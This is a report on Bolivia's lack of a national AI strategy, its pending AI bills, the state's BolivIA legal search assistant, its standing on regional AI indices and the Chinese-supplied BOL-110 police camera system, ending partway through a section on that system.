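# Bolivia's AI policy, its BOL-110 surveillance system and its position on autonomous weapons

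## What Bolivia has in place of a national AI policy

Bolivia has no national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy or AI law. Its governments have produced a general plan for digital government that mentions AI once, and its legislators have introduced several AI bills but passed none. In 2019 the state opened BOL-110, a Chinese-supplied police command and camera system reported to use facial recognition, and in 2026 it launched an AI search assistant for civil servants. Bolivia was also among the early states to call for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a further human decision.

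Four presidents have governed in these years. Evo Morales, of the left-wing Movement for Socialism (MAS), held office from January 2006 until November 2019, when he resigned amid protests over a disputed election. Jeanine Áñez, an opposition senator, led an interim government for a year. Luis Arce, who had been Morales's economy minister, brought the MAS back to power in November 2020 and served a full term. Rodrigo Paz, a senator who ran for the Christian Democratic Party (PDC), won the October 2025 run-off and took office in November. BOL-110 dates from Morales's last year in office, the digital plan from Arce's last year, and the search assistant from Paz's first year.

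Several bodies share responsibility for digital matters. AGETIC, the agency for electronic government and information technology, is under the Ministry of the Presidency and coordinates the central administration's digital work. ADSIB, an older agency, is responsible for developing the "information society" and works on digital signatures. The Vice-Ministry of Telecommunications, part of the Ministry of Public Works, sets network policy. ATT, the telecommunications and transport authority, regulates network operators. The preamble of Gobierno de Bolivia's *Reglamento a la Ley No 164* (2013) describes ATT's role under the 2011 telecommunications law. None of the four has a legal mandate to supervise AI.

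Bolivia has a digital plan in the form of a decree, a set of bills, and an agreement to begin a readiness assessment. Press reports often confuse these with one another and with an AI strategy, which is a government document that sets national goals for AI and assigns responsibility for them. A digital plan covers computerisation in general and may or may not include AI. A bill has no force until the Legislative Assembly passes it and it becomes law. The president and cabinet can issue a supreme decree without a vote in the assembly. It has legal force but ranks below a law, and a later cabinet can replace it. A readiness assessment measures how prepared a country is and doesn't oblige anyone to act.

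Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a dossier of foreign legislation from Argentina's congressional library, lists national AI policies for Bolivia's neighbours Brazil and Chile. Brazil's strategy was established by ministerial order in 2021, and Chile's updated policy was published in January 2025. For Bolivia, the dossier lists two bills and a guide to data protection and responsible AI from InternetBolivia.org, a digital rights foundation. The dossier is selective, but a national strategy would have been an obvious thing to include.

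### Agenda Digital 2030

The nearest thing to an AI strategy is AGETIC's *Agenda Digital 2030*, the state's digital plan. AGETIC began work on it in 2023 by asking public bodies in health, education, policing, planning and other sectors for their existing projects and ideas, and by comparing the digital agendas of other countries in the region. The result is a collection of ministries' projects sorted under headings, with five axes, 18 "pillars" and 62 initiatives. Thirty of the initiatives fall under the axis for health, education, justice, the environment and public safety, and another 21 under digital government. Infrastructure has three, and digital governance has one, an observatory inside AGETIC that will publish progress on the plan.

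Only one initiative, number 12.1.1 under the pillar "intelligent government", mentions AI by name. It provides for a general data model for AI in the public sector, along with data governance and regulatory instruments. The annex gives no further detail, but a data model is usually a shared description of what records contain and how they relate, so that, for example, a health ministry and a tax office can match their records on the same person. This is groundwork for AI systems, but it doesn't settle which systems the state should build or buy, or what limits it should accept on their use.

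Two neighbouring initiatives could involve AI, though they do not mention it. Number 12.2.1 promotes automated assistance for giving citizens information, which might mean a chatbot or a fixed menu of answers. Number 12.2.2 promotes "intelligent technologies" in municipal management through guidelines. Under public safety, number 8.1.1 provides for digital platforms to monitor crime and support decisions, a description broad enough to cover a system like BOL-110. Even on a generous count, only four of the 62 initiatives relate to AI, and only one mentions making rules for it.

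Gobierno de Bolivia's *Decreto Supremo N° 5367*, which Arce and his cabinet signed on 2 April 2025, gives the plan its legal force. The decree approves the Agenda as its annex and applies to the ministries, the bodies under them and public companies, but not to the courts, the municipalities or private firms. AGETIC is responsible for monitoring and evaluation. A final provision rules out additional money from the national treasury, so each ministry has to pay for its initiatives from its existing budget.

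That last clause probably matters more than the wording of 12.1.1. The annex sets no deadline, budget or target for any initiative, although its chapter on governance calls for performance indicators. It names lead ministries only for whole axes, and four ministries share the 21 initiatives on digital government. A minister could therefore do nothing about the data model before 2030 without missing a deadline, and would share responsibility with three others. AGETIC also aligned all 62 initiatives with a national development plan that ran only to 2025, and seven months after the decree the government that had written both documents was out of office.

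### The bills

Legislators have been more active on AI than ministers. The oldest of the current bills is PLS 178/2024-2025, which the Senate published on 20 February 2025. In July 2025 the Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación listed it as still before the Senate and a second bill, PL 558/2024-2025, a "General Law of Artificial Intelligence" from June, as before the Chamber of Deputies. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in an overview of Bolivian AI rules for companies, lists three pending bills: PLS 178 and two from the following legislative year, PL 288/2025-2026 and PL 310/2025-2026. The firm names no sponsors and reports no committee stage or vote. PL 310 has nearly the same title as PL 558 and may be the same text reintroduced after the change of parliament, but the title is the only evidence for that.

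| Bill | Who it would cover | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLS 178/2024-2025 | Public and private parties that develop, sell, deploy or use AI affecting people in Bolivia | Explanations of automated decisions; transparency for providers; monitoring and audits of high-risk systems; bans on some manipulative and other high-risk practices | A new regulator, ARIA, with power to make rules and impose sanctions |
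| PL 288/2025-2026 | AI systems, sorted into minimum, moderate, elevated and maximum risk | Risk management and other compliance duties for developers and deployers | No body named in Morrison Foerster's summary |
| PL 310/2025-2026 | Public and private, domestic and foreign parties operating in Bolivia | General principles: ethical use, security, transparency, non-discrimination, fundamental rights | No body named in Morrison Foerster's summary |

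PLS 178 is the most developed on enforcement. In an explanatory statement attached to Cámara de Senadores de Bolivia's *Proyecto de Ley de Promoción, Gestión y Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, its sponsors call it a framework law that opens the way for later, more specialised ones, and say they do not intend to set regulations themselves. They would leave that to an Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (ARIA), which could issue specific rules and punish breaches, while prosecutors would handle crimes. This seems slightly at odds with the list of rights, audits and prohibitions that Morrison Foerster finds in the bill. The two descriptions can both be right if the bill states the duties in general terms and ARIA defines what counts as high risk or as an adequate explanation. In that case, much would depend on who ran ARIA and on its budget, and the explanatory statement does not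 discuss funding.

The same statement lists many other laws that its drafters think Bolivia needs, covering personal data, AI transparency, liability and impact assessment, as well as changes to the criminal code. The senators were proposing an AI regulator when most of the laws it would rely on did not exist.

PL 288 instead bases its obligations on how a system is used, much as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does. Its elevated-risk category covers AI in employment, credit scoring, education, health, essential services and law enforcement. Of the three bills, it has the clearest consequences for ordinary cases. A bank that used a model to refuse loans would fall into the elevated-risk category whatever technique the model used, and a police force that matched faces from street cameras apparently would too. PL 310 would bind the widest range of parties, but its content is the thinnest,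 at least in summary. A firm could read its principles and still not know what to do to comply.

There may also be another bill. On 25 October 2026 the Bolivian news site eju.tv reported that the national legislators from the department of Cochabamba would introduce an AI bill the following week (*Brigada Parlamentaria de Cochabamba alista un proyecto de ley sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026). Israel Mérida, a deputy of the opposition alliance Libre, announced it on state television. His examples were online medical appointments, access to one's own medical records and a way to find the nearest health centre. These services are useful, but none needs AI, and the first two are already in Agenda Digital 2030 as initiatives 4.2.2 and 4.2.1. According to eju.tv, Mariela Baldivieso, then a deputy for the party Comunidad Ciudadana, had sponsored a similar bill in the previous legislature, but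 the site does not give its number.

No party can count on the votes to pass any of this alone. In December 2025 the Senate rejected the state budget that Arce's government had drafted, with only 12 of the 33 senators present voting in favour. Brujula Digital (2025) reported that Libre and part of Paz's own PDC opposed it. A vote on a predecessor's budget is weak evidence about a vote on AI, where positions are less fixed, but it does show that the president's party does not vote as a bloc and that a bill would need patient sponsors in more than one party. So far, each new group of legislators has tended to write its own bill.

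### Under Paz: an assessment and a search tool

The Paz government has not issued an AI strategy. It has taken two smaller steps, through two different parts of the state.

AGETIC has agreed with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, to begin a Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which UNESCO designed to help governments apply its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. All 193 member states adopted that recommendation. In a RAM, a national team completes a long questionnaire on the country's laws, institutions, economy, research, education and infrastructure, consults people outside government, and publishes a report with recommendations. The assessment is attractive for Bolivia because it covers data protection, procurement and oversight together, which no domestic document has done, but the government may accept the report without acting on it.

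The other step is a working product, "BolivIA" (IA is the Spanish abbreviation for AI), which the planning minister, Fernando Romero, presented on 8 August 2026. eju.tv's *Bolivia da un paso hacia la soberanía tecnológica* (2026) describes it as a sovereign AI model developed from within the Bolivian state. In its first stage, it answers civil servants' questions about laws, decrees and resolutions. Romero called the launch the beginning of a strategy to develop the country's own AI capabilities, but that strategy is an intention with no written text.

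Judging by the ministry's description, BolivIA is a common type of question-answering system. When a user types a question, the software searches a store of legal texts by matching both words and meaning, so a question about "dismissal" can also find an article on "termination of employment". A language model then writes an answer from the passages found and cites them. The system runs in the state's own computing centres, so queries need not pass through a foreign company's servers.

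The ministry claimed more for the tool than this design can support. An official whom eju.tv identifies only as Pinto said that BolivIA cuts legal research from hours to seconds and that "it does not hallucinate, it does not invent". Searching before answering reduces invention, and exact citations let a careful reader catch mistakes. But a model can cite a real article and misstate it, or miss a later decree that amended it, and a civil servant in a hurry may not open the citation. An error rate on a set of test questions would show how often the tool makes such mistakes, but eju.tv's account of the launch doesn't include one.

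The account also omits which language model writes the answers, which affects how far the system can be called "sovereign". A freely downloadable foreign model installed on Bolivian machines could do everything the ministry described. That would still be useful, since the state would control the data and nobody abroad could switch the service off, but it would fall well short of a model that Bolivians had trained.

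BolivIA came from the Planning Ministry, which is not among the four lead ministries for digital government in Agenda Digital 2030. It also avoids the problem that initiative 12.1.1 is meant to solve, because it works with laws, which are public, already written down and contain hardly any personal data. A tool to detect benefit fraud or rank patients for surgery would need linked records about individuals, and Bolivia has very little law governing such records.

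### The missing data protection law

As of September 2025, Bolivia had no general data protection law and no law on access to public information. According to the explanatory statement to PLS 178, several data protection bills ended up in the assembly's archive without ever being considered. The laws that AGETIC counts as the framework for digital transformation deal with other matters, mainly telecommunications, electronic government, free software and "digital citizenship", the scheme Bolivians use to identify themselves to the state online.

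People do have a constitutional remedy, the "action for the protection of privacy" created by article 130 of the 2009 constitution. Anyone can go to court if they believe that somebody is unlawfully preventing them from seeing, contesting, correcting or deleting data about them in a public or private database. They can also go to court if the data affect their privacy, image, honour or reputation. Under article 131, the case follows the procedure for *amparo*, Bolivia's general action for defending constitutional rights, and a judge who finds for the claimant orders the holder to reveal, delete or correct the data.

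On paper this is a strong right, and it binds companies as well as the state. But a person has to know or suspect that a file exists, find a lawyer and bring the case. Nobody has a standing duty to inspect databases before harm occurs, and the articles do not require whoever collects the data to announce the collection, state its purpose or delete the records after a time. A general data protection law would normally impose those duties on the collector and give an authority the power to check compliance.

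This difference matters more with AI. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of where she lives, her file may contain no errors. She could use the privacy action to get her data, and perhaps to correct any errors, but the constitutional text does not entitle her to an explanation of how her address affected the decision. PLS 178 would address that with its rights on automated decisions and explanations. Face recognition in the street is harder still to challenge, because a passer-by cannot tell whether a camera has matched her face to a record and so has no obvious occasion to sue.

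Bolivia's constitution recognises a right to information, but the country has no access-to-information law. Such a law would normally set deadlines, define what officials may keep secret and provide an appeal when they refuse a request. Without one, a journalist who wants the contract or the accuracy tests for a public AI system depends heavily on the goodwill of the officials who bought it.

### Data first, or rules first?

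In 2023 AGETIC officials defended the absence of AI rules by arguing that Bolivia should sort out its data and connectivity before regulating AI. Agenda Digital 2030, which the agency was preparing at the time, follows the same order. Most of its initiatives concern platforms and records, and its one AI initiative concerns a data model.

The agency's own figures partly support the argument. In 2023, 85.73% of urban households and 49.29% of rural ones had internet access, while 42.7% of urban households and 10.11% of rural ones had a computer. A basic fixed broadband plan cost the equivalent of 8.63% of GDP per head, against an average of 3.73% in the Americas and 2.21% worldwide. With so many homes offline, and public bodies still connecting their databases to one another, a detailed code for AI developers could look like regulation of an industry that Bolivia hardly has. It would also need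 inspectors, and the decree on the digital plan shows that the last government was prepared to spend little or no new money.

The foundation InternetBolivia.org answers that adoption is already under way. *Bolivia en la era de la IA* (León, Méndez and colleagues, 2025), a study written from the foundation's perspective and published by the German Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, starts from the premise that AI tools have spread to a mass public since late 2022 and that some governments were automating data analysis before then. The study calls use within Bolivia "incipient", but its argument depends only on people and institutions already using these systems before any rules exist.

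Here the connectivity figures support the opposite conclusion. People need only a phone to use a chatbot, and by AGETIC's count 97.4% of Bolivians live within reach of mobile internet, with 90 active mobile internet lines for every 100 inhabitants in June 2024. Some people hold two lines, so the share of users is lower. Mobile data is also relatively cheap: a 2-gigabyte plan cost 1.52% of GDP per head in 2023, below the average for the Americas. An employer or a bank can buy screening software from abroad regardless of the state of rural fibre. BOL-110 has been open since 2019 and BolivIA since August 2026, so the government did not wait for its own sequence either.

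The argument from sequence is strongest against an ambitious AI statute with risk tiers, audits and a new authority to run them. Bolivia might do well to wait for the RAM's findings first, or to begin with the few uses that can deprive somebody of a job, a loan or their liberty. The argument is a weak reason to postpone data protection, because deciding who may collect, combine and keep personal records is part of putting a country's data in order. AGETIC's own initiative 12.1.1 puts the data model, data governance and the regulatory instruments in one task.

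## What the AI indices measure and why Bolivia scores low

An AI readiness index scores countries, usually out of 100, on how well placed they are to develop, use and govern AI. Its compilers gather dozens of statistics, such as download speeds, the number of AI researchers and whether the government has an AI strategy, then convert each one to a common scale and take a weighted average. The score can roughly show whether a country has the institutions, networks and skills that AI work needs. The compilers don't test any AI systems, so the score can't show whether those already running in the country are accurate, safe or lawful. For example, publishing an AI strategy would raise a country's score, but running a faulty fraud detector would not lower it.

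The most detailed index for Bolivia is the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA). Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, has produced it since 2023, more recently with CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region. The index classes countries above 60 points as "pioneers", those from 35 to 60 as "adopters", and those below 35 as "explorers". *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial* (Belaich, 2026) reports that the fourth edition, published in October 2026, uses 126 indicators for 20 countries. Chile leads with 71.4 points, followed by Brazil with 68.4 and Uruguay with 67. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) lists Bolivia among seven countries below 35, along with Paraguay, Jamaica, Cuba, Guatemala, Honduras and Venezuela.

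### Where Bolivia loses points

*Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) gives Bolivia 26.06 points, compared with a regional average of 42.98, and ranks it 18th out of 19 countries, ahead of only Venezuela. The total combines three "dimensions", whose weights can be worked out from the country tables. Weights of 40, 35 and 25 percent reproduce the published totals for Bolivia, Argentina and the regional average to the second decimal.

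| Dimension (ILIA 2025) | Weight | Bolivia | Regional average | Points lost against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling factors: infrastructure, data, skills | 40% | 32.23 | 43.81 | 4.6 |
| Research, development and adoption | 35% | 27.20 | 38.75 | 4.0 |
| Governance | 25% | 14.59 | 47.57 | 8.2 |
| Total | 100% | 26.06 | 42.98 | 16.9 |

Governance has the smallest weight of any dimension but accounts for almost half the gap. More than half of governance's share comes from its "vision and institutions" component, where Bolivia scores zero. Bolivia has no AI strategy, no public body dedicated to AI and no arrangement for involving society in AI policy, and the digital plan approved in 2025 earned no points there. Bolivia also scores zero for data protection, against an average of 68.42, because it is one of four countries with neither rules nor an authority for it.

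On AI regulation, however, Bolivia scores 50 points, above the average of 39.47. Soto and colleagues explain that it is one of eleven countries with a legislative initiative under way. A pending bill therefore receives half the available points, whatever its chances of passing.

The other half of the gap would take longer to close. Bolivia had no 5G service, while average coverage in the region was 22.6%. Mobile download speeds were 13.4 megabits per second, compared with a regional average of 61.27. That is fast enough for a text chatbot but too slow to move large files or work with video easily. The country also had the region's lowest score for professional AI training and no AI research centre with at least three years of activity.

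Bolivia does well on some indicators. It scored 77.1 for internet exchange points, where local networks pass traffic to one another without sending it abroad, about double the regional average of 38.3. It ranked third in the region for productivity in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, and fifth for the quality of that code. Some Bolivian programmers are evidently doing well without much formal AI training at home. Supporting them might be a better low-cost first step for the government than investing in a supercomputer.

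### What a strategy would add

The same tables show how much a published strategy could be worth. Vision and institutions make up half of the governance score, and the strategy makes up half of that part. With governance at 25 percent of the total, the calculation is

0.25 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 100 = 6.25 points.

A strategy with full marks would therefore raise Bolivia's score from 26.06 to 32.31, if nothing else changed. Bolivia would still be classed as an explorer and would be more than ten points below the regional average.

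A first AI policy is unlikely to get full marks, but it doesn't need to be very strong to get a respectable one. Argentina launched an AI policy in 2019 and hasn't updated it. Soto and colleagues note that it lacked continuity but still give it 64.81 out of 100, far above the regional average of 38.84. A Bolivian policy with the same mark would add about four points to the country's overall score.

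If Bolivia also named a responsible institution and set up a public consultation, full marks on all three items would add 12.5 points and raise its total to 38.56. That would place it in the adopter category without any new infrastructure or technical training. With Argentina's marks on the same three items, Bolivia would reach 34.80, just short of that category.

A data protection law would add much less to the score than a strategy. Regulation has a weight of 30 percent within governance, and the published scores fit a weight of 20 percent for data protection within regulation. A full mark for data protection would therefore add 1.5 points to the total, about a quarter of the most a strategy could add. A finance minister choosing reforms by their effect on ILIA would start with the strategy, although data protection surely matters more to someone whose health records a ministry wants to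 link to a new system.

One argument for the heavier weight is that somebody has to coordinate ministries, universities and regulators, and a strategy can assign that job. Soto and colleagues argue that the lack of a strategy limits the Bolivian state's ability to guide and sustain AI development. But they also summarize the region as "mucho plan y poca acción" (much planning and little action), which weakens the case. By their count, nine countries had national strategies in 2025, and only a few of those had assigned a budget, drawn up an implementation plan or set indicators of impact.

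The 2026 edition shows the same pattern on a larger scale. TeleSemana reports that 85% of the countries now have a strategy, which would be 17 of 20. Only Brazil and Colombia have a budget for theirs, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026). The jump from nine strategies to 17 in one edition is so large that the compilers may have changed what they count. If they did not, Bolivia's lack of a strategy has become much more unusual, though most of its neighbours have not funded theirs.

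### Has Bolivia improved?

Bolivia appears to have made a lot of progress. *Bolivia*, the country sheet in ILIA's 2024 edition, shows the country's total score rising from 15.1 points in 2023 to 26.00 in 2024, and its rank moving from last of 12 countries to 16th of 19. Its governance score rose from zero to 10.06 but was still the lowest in the region, against an average of 37.46.

A change in the index's weights alone accounts for about 3.2 of the 10.9 points Bolivia gained between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 total is a simple average of the three dimensions, and each dimension is a simple average of its parts. The 2024 total fits the unequal weights described above. Applying those weights to Bolivia's 2023 scores raises that year's total from 15.1 to 18.3.

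The largest single contribution, about 4.2 points, came from adoption, which rose from 9.87 to 49.48. Bolivians' use of AI probably didn't grow fivefold in a year, and the 2024 score did not measure it directly. One of the score's two components, industry, drew on medium- and high-technology manufacturing and its share of industrial value added. The other, government, drew on digital government. *Bolivia* attributes the rise to results for industry and to variables on the state's digital transformation. These may reflect a country's capacity to adopt AI, but a factory can make machinery and a tax office can put its forms online without using AI.

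The skills score rose by almost 18 points, which the 2024 sheet attributes to new variables, including science and engineering graduates and computing content in secondary schools. Bolivia presumably had such graduates and lessons in 2023 too, but the index did not count them.

The 2024 edition also seems to contain an arithmetic error. It gave Bolivia 20.39 and 15.41 on the two components of innovation and development, but a combined score of 28.59. A weighted average can't be higher than both of its components. The 2025 edition revises the combined score to 17.90, the simple average of the two, and also lowers the 2024 research score from 27.49 to 21.38. These two changes reduce Bolivia's 2024 total to 24.03 and move it from 16th to 18th.

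In June 2026, *De explorar a liderar en IA*, an opinion piece by Quezada Salvatierra in the Bolivian newspaper El Deber, still cited the uncorrected figures for the 2024 index, 16th place and 26 points.

The regional average for 2024 had the same fault: 42.53 for innovation and development, from components of 31.57 and 20.93. This matters for any calculation of Bolivia's gap that year. With the scores as first published, the arithmetic looks tidy:

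0.40 × 28.61 + 0.35 × 34.42 + 0.25 × 10.06 = 26.0.

The regional average on the same weights was 42.08, which was 16.1 points above Bolivia's score. Governance accounted for about 6.9 points of that gap. The governance figure is still valid because the correction did not change Bolivia's governance score, but the 16.1-point gap is not, because both totals included the faulty component.

Bolivia's score rose two points in 2025, from the corrected 24.03, and the country stayed 18th. Soto and colleagues warn that the two editions are not directly comparable, because they changed the indicators and criteria again. Bolivia's adoption score fell from 49.48 to 41.50 after they added measures of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, and of visits to AI websites. The drop is therefore weak evidence of decline, just as the earlier jump was weak evidence of progress. The newer edition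 does at least include data on people using AI. Bolivia recorded 2.1 visits to AI sites per internet user, level with Mexico and below the regional average of 3.1.

The results for master's degrees in AI are a smaller example of this instability. The 2024 sheet put Bolivia above the regional average for such programmes at accredited universities, while the 2025 sheet reported that it had none. In 2026, according to TeleSemana, all 20 countries had them. Universities may have opened and closed courses, but a change in what counts as an AI degree seems at least as likely an explanation.

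Some of the 2025 gains could be real. Bolivia's scores for infrastructure and data both rose, and its governance score went from 10.06 to 14.59, with better marks for international participation and regulation. But its rank has hardly changed, from last in 2023 to second to last in each of the next two editions, on the corrected figures. Rank depends on which other countries are included, but here it is a better guide than the change in points.

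### Other indices

Three international indices also cover Bolivia, though they overlap with ILIA too much to count as three independent confirmations.

The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, is the closest to ILIA in purpose. It ranks governments by how prepared they are to use AI in public services. Like ILIA, it has counted whether a country has a national AI strategy, so Bolivia can lose points on both indices for not having one.

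The Global Data Barometer, which covers how governments manage, publish and use data for the public good, gave Bolivia 24 out of 100 in 2025. Bolivia's data score in ILIA that year was 27.85. That score makes up a tenth of the ILIA total and consists of a single indicator, the "data barometer". The indicator is apparently built on the same survey, so the two results are close to being a single finding.

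The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to covering what readiness scores leave out, because it examines whether countries have adopted and acted on protections for people affected by AI, including human rights protections. In its first edition, in 2024, Bolivia scored 1.45 out of 100 and ranked 117th of 138 countries. The rank means little because the 21 countries below Bolivia all scored between 0 and 1.45.

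Even this index mainly covers rules, programmes and public activity. A score of 1.45 means that researchers found almost no protections in Bolivia. The score does not measure how much harm AI has done there, which depends on which systems the state and companies use and on whom. A country with no AI rules and hardly any AI could score the same as one with no rules and widespread camera surveillance.

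ILIA's directors, Álvaro Soto and Rodrigo Durán, acknowledge part of the problem in their foreword to the 2025 edition. They propose adding measures of the quality of use, such as tests of how a model's output changes when its inputs change, and ways to trace and explain its decisions. Before anyone could apply these measures to Bolivia, they would have to find out which systems public bodies operate, what each one does and how often it is wrong.

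## BOL-110, the police surveillance system supplied by China's CEIEC

BOL-110 is the Bolivian state's best-known attempt to use AI. It is an integrated security system that brings emergency calls, street cameras, patrol cars and police records together in one control room, though published accounts disagree about how many cameras it has. Bolivia bought it from the China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC), a state company, with loans from a Chinese state bank, and named it after the police emergency number, 110. President Evo Morales opened the first phase, for La Paz and the neighbouring city of El Alto, on 20 August 2019.

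### How the system works

Suppose someone robs a minibus in El Alto. A passenger dials 110, or the driver presses an emergency button that transmits the vehicle's position. An operator in the command centre, in the Miraflores district of La Paz, notes the place and type of crime, calls up the nearest camera and checks which patrol car is closest. A dispatcher then radios the crew. The centre keeps a record of the call, positions, times and video, which detectives can consult later. An operator who sees the robbery on a screen can start the same process without a call.

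All of this can be done with radios, satellite positioning and enough staff in one room, without AI. These probably provide most of the help such a centre can give a robbery victim. Recognition software is more useful for finding people and vehicles that nobody has called about.

With plain video monitoring, a person watches the footage live or replays it. Facial recognition software finds a face in the picture, turns its features into a list of numbers and compares that list with others made from stored photographs. If two lists are similar enough, the operator gets an alert. Number-plate software reads the characters on a plate and checks them against a list, such as one of stolen cars. Because a plate is linked to a registered owner, a network of plate readers can also show where somebody has driven.

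BOL-110 certainly had video monitoring, but the evidence for facial recognition is weaker. Diálogo Américas, a magazine published by US Southern Command, the military headquarters for most of Latin America, reported that Bolivia had added 600 facial recognition cameras to more than 2,000 cameras already in the streets, but gave no source for describing the new ones that way. Biometric Update's *Chinese biometric surveillance technology deployed internationally amid criticism* repeated the figures and credited them to the magazine, so it isn't independent evidence. León Coronado (2020), in *Privacidad en Bolivia*, a study for InternetBolivia.org, called facial recognition one of the system's main features, but said only that the cameras "would have" the capability. Morales spoke of "artificial intelligence" at the opening, but the equipment he listed there, according to *Inauguran nuevo sistema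 para combatir inseguridad* in the Bolivian newspaper El País, included nothing specific to faces.

Wilfredo Chávez, the vice-minister for citizen security, told a radio station that the government intended to buy 840 more cameras in the second phase to add number-plate reading.

The state bought roughly 600 cameras, and at least some of them could probably feed face-matching software. To identify people, the police would also have needed the software itself, a set of photographs to search and a threshold for what counts as a match. None of these accounts describes the ones they used.

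AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary that tracks Chinese lending, provides the fullest inventory apart from Morales's. Its entry for the first phase, *China Eximbank provides RMB 350 million government concessional loan for Phase I*, differs from his on almost every line.

| Equipment | Morales at the opening, in El País | AidData |
|---|---|---|
| Street cameras | 550 | 620 |
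| Control-room consoles | Not given | 32 |
| Patrol cars | 100, with cameras | "Intelligent" cars, number not given |
| Drones | 5 | 5 |
| Radios | 60 sets | 100 for patrol cars, 500 for officers |
| Taxis or public transport vehicles with safety equipment | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Community alarms | 2,500 | Not given |

Some of the differences may come from mixing the two phases, which AidData's researchers could not fully separate.

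The "more than 2,000" older cameras are probably a national total. In May 2017 China gave the police 570 cameras for La Paz, El Alto, Cochabamba and Santa Cruz, and the minister of government, Carlos Romero, said this brought the number in use nationwide to 2,325, according to AidData. Nobody described those cameras as recognising faces, so adding the figures together to get 2,600 facial recognition cameras in La Paz would be a mistake.

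The system has 620 cameras and 32 consoles, or about 19 cameras per console. One person can't watch that many at once, so most of the footage would be useful only after a crime, when somebody knew where and when to look. Automatic recognition can check every picture, but it can also produce many false alarms. Suppose the cameras scan 100,000 faces in a day and ten belong to wanted people. If the software catches nine of the ten and wrongly matches one in every thousand of the others, it will produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones, which means about 92% of its alerts would be wrong.

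León Coronado cites a misidentification rate of 96% in connection with Buenos Aires and London. That figure is plausible as a share of alerts, but hardly as a share of everyone who walked past the cameras. In the same study, León Coronado credits CEIEC and the Chinese company Huawei with a system that can identify any of 1.3 billion people in three seconds, with a target accuracy of 90%. Those numbers come from a newspaper article about a planned national database in China, so they are no guide to the system La Paz received.

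### The loans and the contract

The legal basis for BOL-110 predates the project. Under Article 47 of Law 264, Asamblea Legislativa Plurinacional's *Ley del Sistema Nacional de Seguridad Ciudadana* (2012), the Ministry of Government and local governments must provide the police with electronic surveillance systems and automatic dispatch centres, and the police must operate all such systems. The cabinet cited this article in Gobierno de Bolivia's *Decreto Supremo N° 3024* (2016), which authorised the ambassador to China to sign a loan with the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank).

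The two sides signed the loan, for up to 350 million yuan (then about $50 million), on 19 December 2016, and the Asamblea Legislativa Plurinacional approved it the next month in *Ley N° 895* (2017). In June 2018 they signed a second loan for the same amount in yuan, by then worth about $54 million, which the assembly approved in *Ley N° 1089* (2018). The second phase would put control centres in Santa Cruz, Warnes, El Alto, Trinidad, Cobija and Oruro, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 350 million government concessional loan for BOL-110*.

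Both loans run for 15 years at 2% interest. Morales put the cost at $50 million for the first phase and $55 million for the second, so Chinese credit covered nearly all of the announced cost. China Eximbank paid out $47.3 million of the first loan in 2017, the year work began.

AidData names CEIEC as the contractor for both phases. León Coronado also names Huawei. Diálogo Américas instead names "China National Electronics Service Company Limited", which may be a related company or a garbled version of CEIEC's name.

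Each of the two loan laws consists of a single article approving the borrowing. Neither specifies the equipment, software, item prices or maintenance terms, which would normally be in the commercial contract with CEIEC. That contract could settle the question of facial recognition and show whether CEIEC kept remote access to the system. Such access is relevant to a warning from the American organisation Freedom House that Chinese suppliers could use the data they handle abroad to Beijing's advantage.

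### After Morales

Morales resigned on 10 November 2019, less than twelve weeks after the opening. The interim government of Jeanine Áñez continued the project. On 19 August 2020, Concejo Municipal de Santa Cruz de la Sierra's *Resolución Municipal 173/2019-2020* (2020) ratified an agreement with the Ministry of Government to bring BOL-110 to Bolivia's largest city. The councillors relied on a 2018 municipal report, which concluded that the project would help the police respond and reduce crime.

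AidData says the second phase was completed on 20 August 2019, which is almost certainly wrong. Morales opened the first phase that day, a year before the vote in Santa Cruz, and China Eximbank had paid out only $30.5 million of the second loan by the end of 2019. Some of AidData's later figures for this loan are identical to those for the first, so they don't reliably show how much of the expansion went ahead.

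Bolivia began repaying the principal of the first loan in 2022 and still owed $41.8 million at the end of 2023, according to AidData. The last instalment is due in December 2031. President Rodrigo Paz's government must therefore keep paying for the system, whatever its condition.

The system's condition is unclear. Several reports from 2026 describe public cameras in Bolivia, mostly in discouraging terms, but don't tie them to BOL-110. In Cochabamba, only 30 of 528 cameras worked in July, according to Silva, Verduguez and Guzmán's *Informe revela que solo 30 de 528 cámaras de seguridad funcionan* (2026). The police had checked the footage after the murder of a street money changer and found blurred images. In Bermejo, on the Argentine border, 300 cameras that cost 20 million bolivianos have never been used. The police refused to accept the system, according to eju.tv's *Bermejo* (2026), and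 a legal case over it was dismissed.

Law 264 helps explain how that can happen. It requires local governments to help pay for surveillance equipment but allows only the police to operate it. If the police reject a system, the town that bought it cannot legally run it alone.

La Paz seems to be in better shape. Joel Montaño, the city's director of citizen security, said in Erbol's *Entrada Universitaria* (2026) that La Paz has more than 1,000 cameras and over 600 kilometres of optical fibre. For a university parade that September, the city planned a monitoring centre that would work with the police and staff of "the 110 system". If that phrase refers to BOL-110, at least part of the system was still operating seven years after it opened, but it could also refer to the emergency telephone line.

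Paz has continued to invest in policing with live images. El Día's *Gobierno entrega drones a la Policía Boliviana para modernizar las tareas* (2026) reported that in July 2026 his government gave the police drones and vehicles that provide instant pictures for early warning and crime prevention. It isn't clear whether this equipment feeds into the BOL-110 command centre, or whether anyone has audited BOL-110, brought charges over its purchase or made plans to replace it.

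### The case for it as a crime-fighting tool

At the opening, Morales described citizen security as a central concern of his government. He said that the police had few vehicles, poor buildings and low pay when he took office in 2006, and that BOL-110 was part of fixing these problems. Romero promised that the system would make Bolivia "the safest country on the continent".

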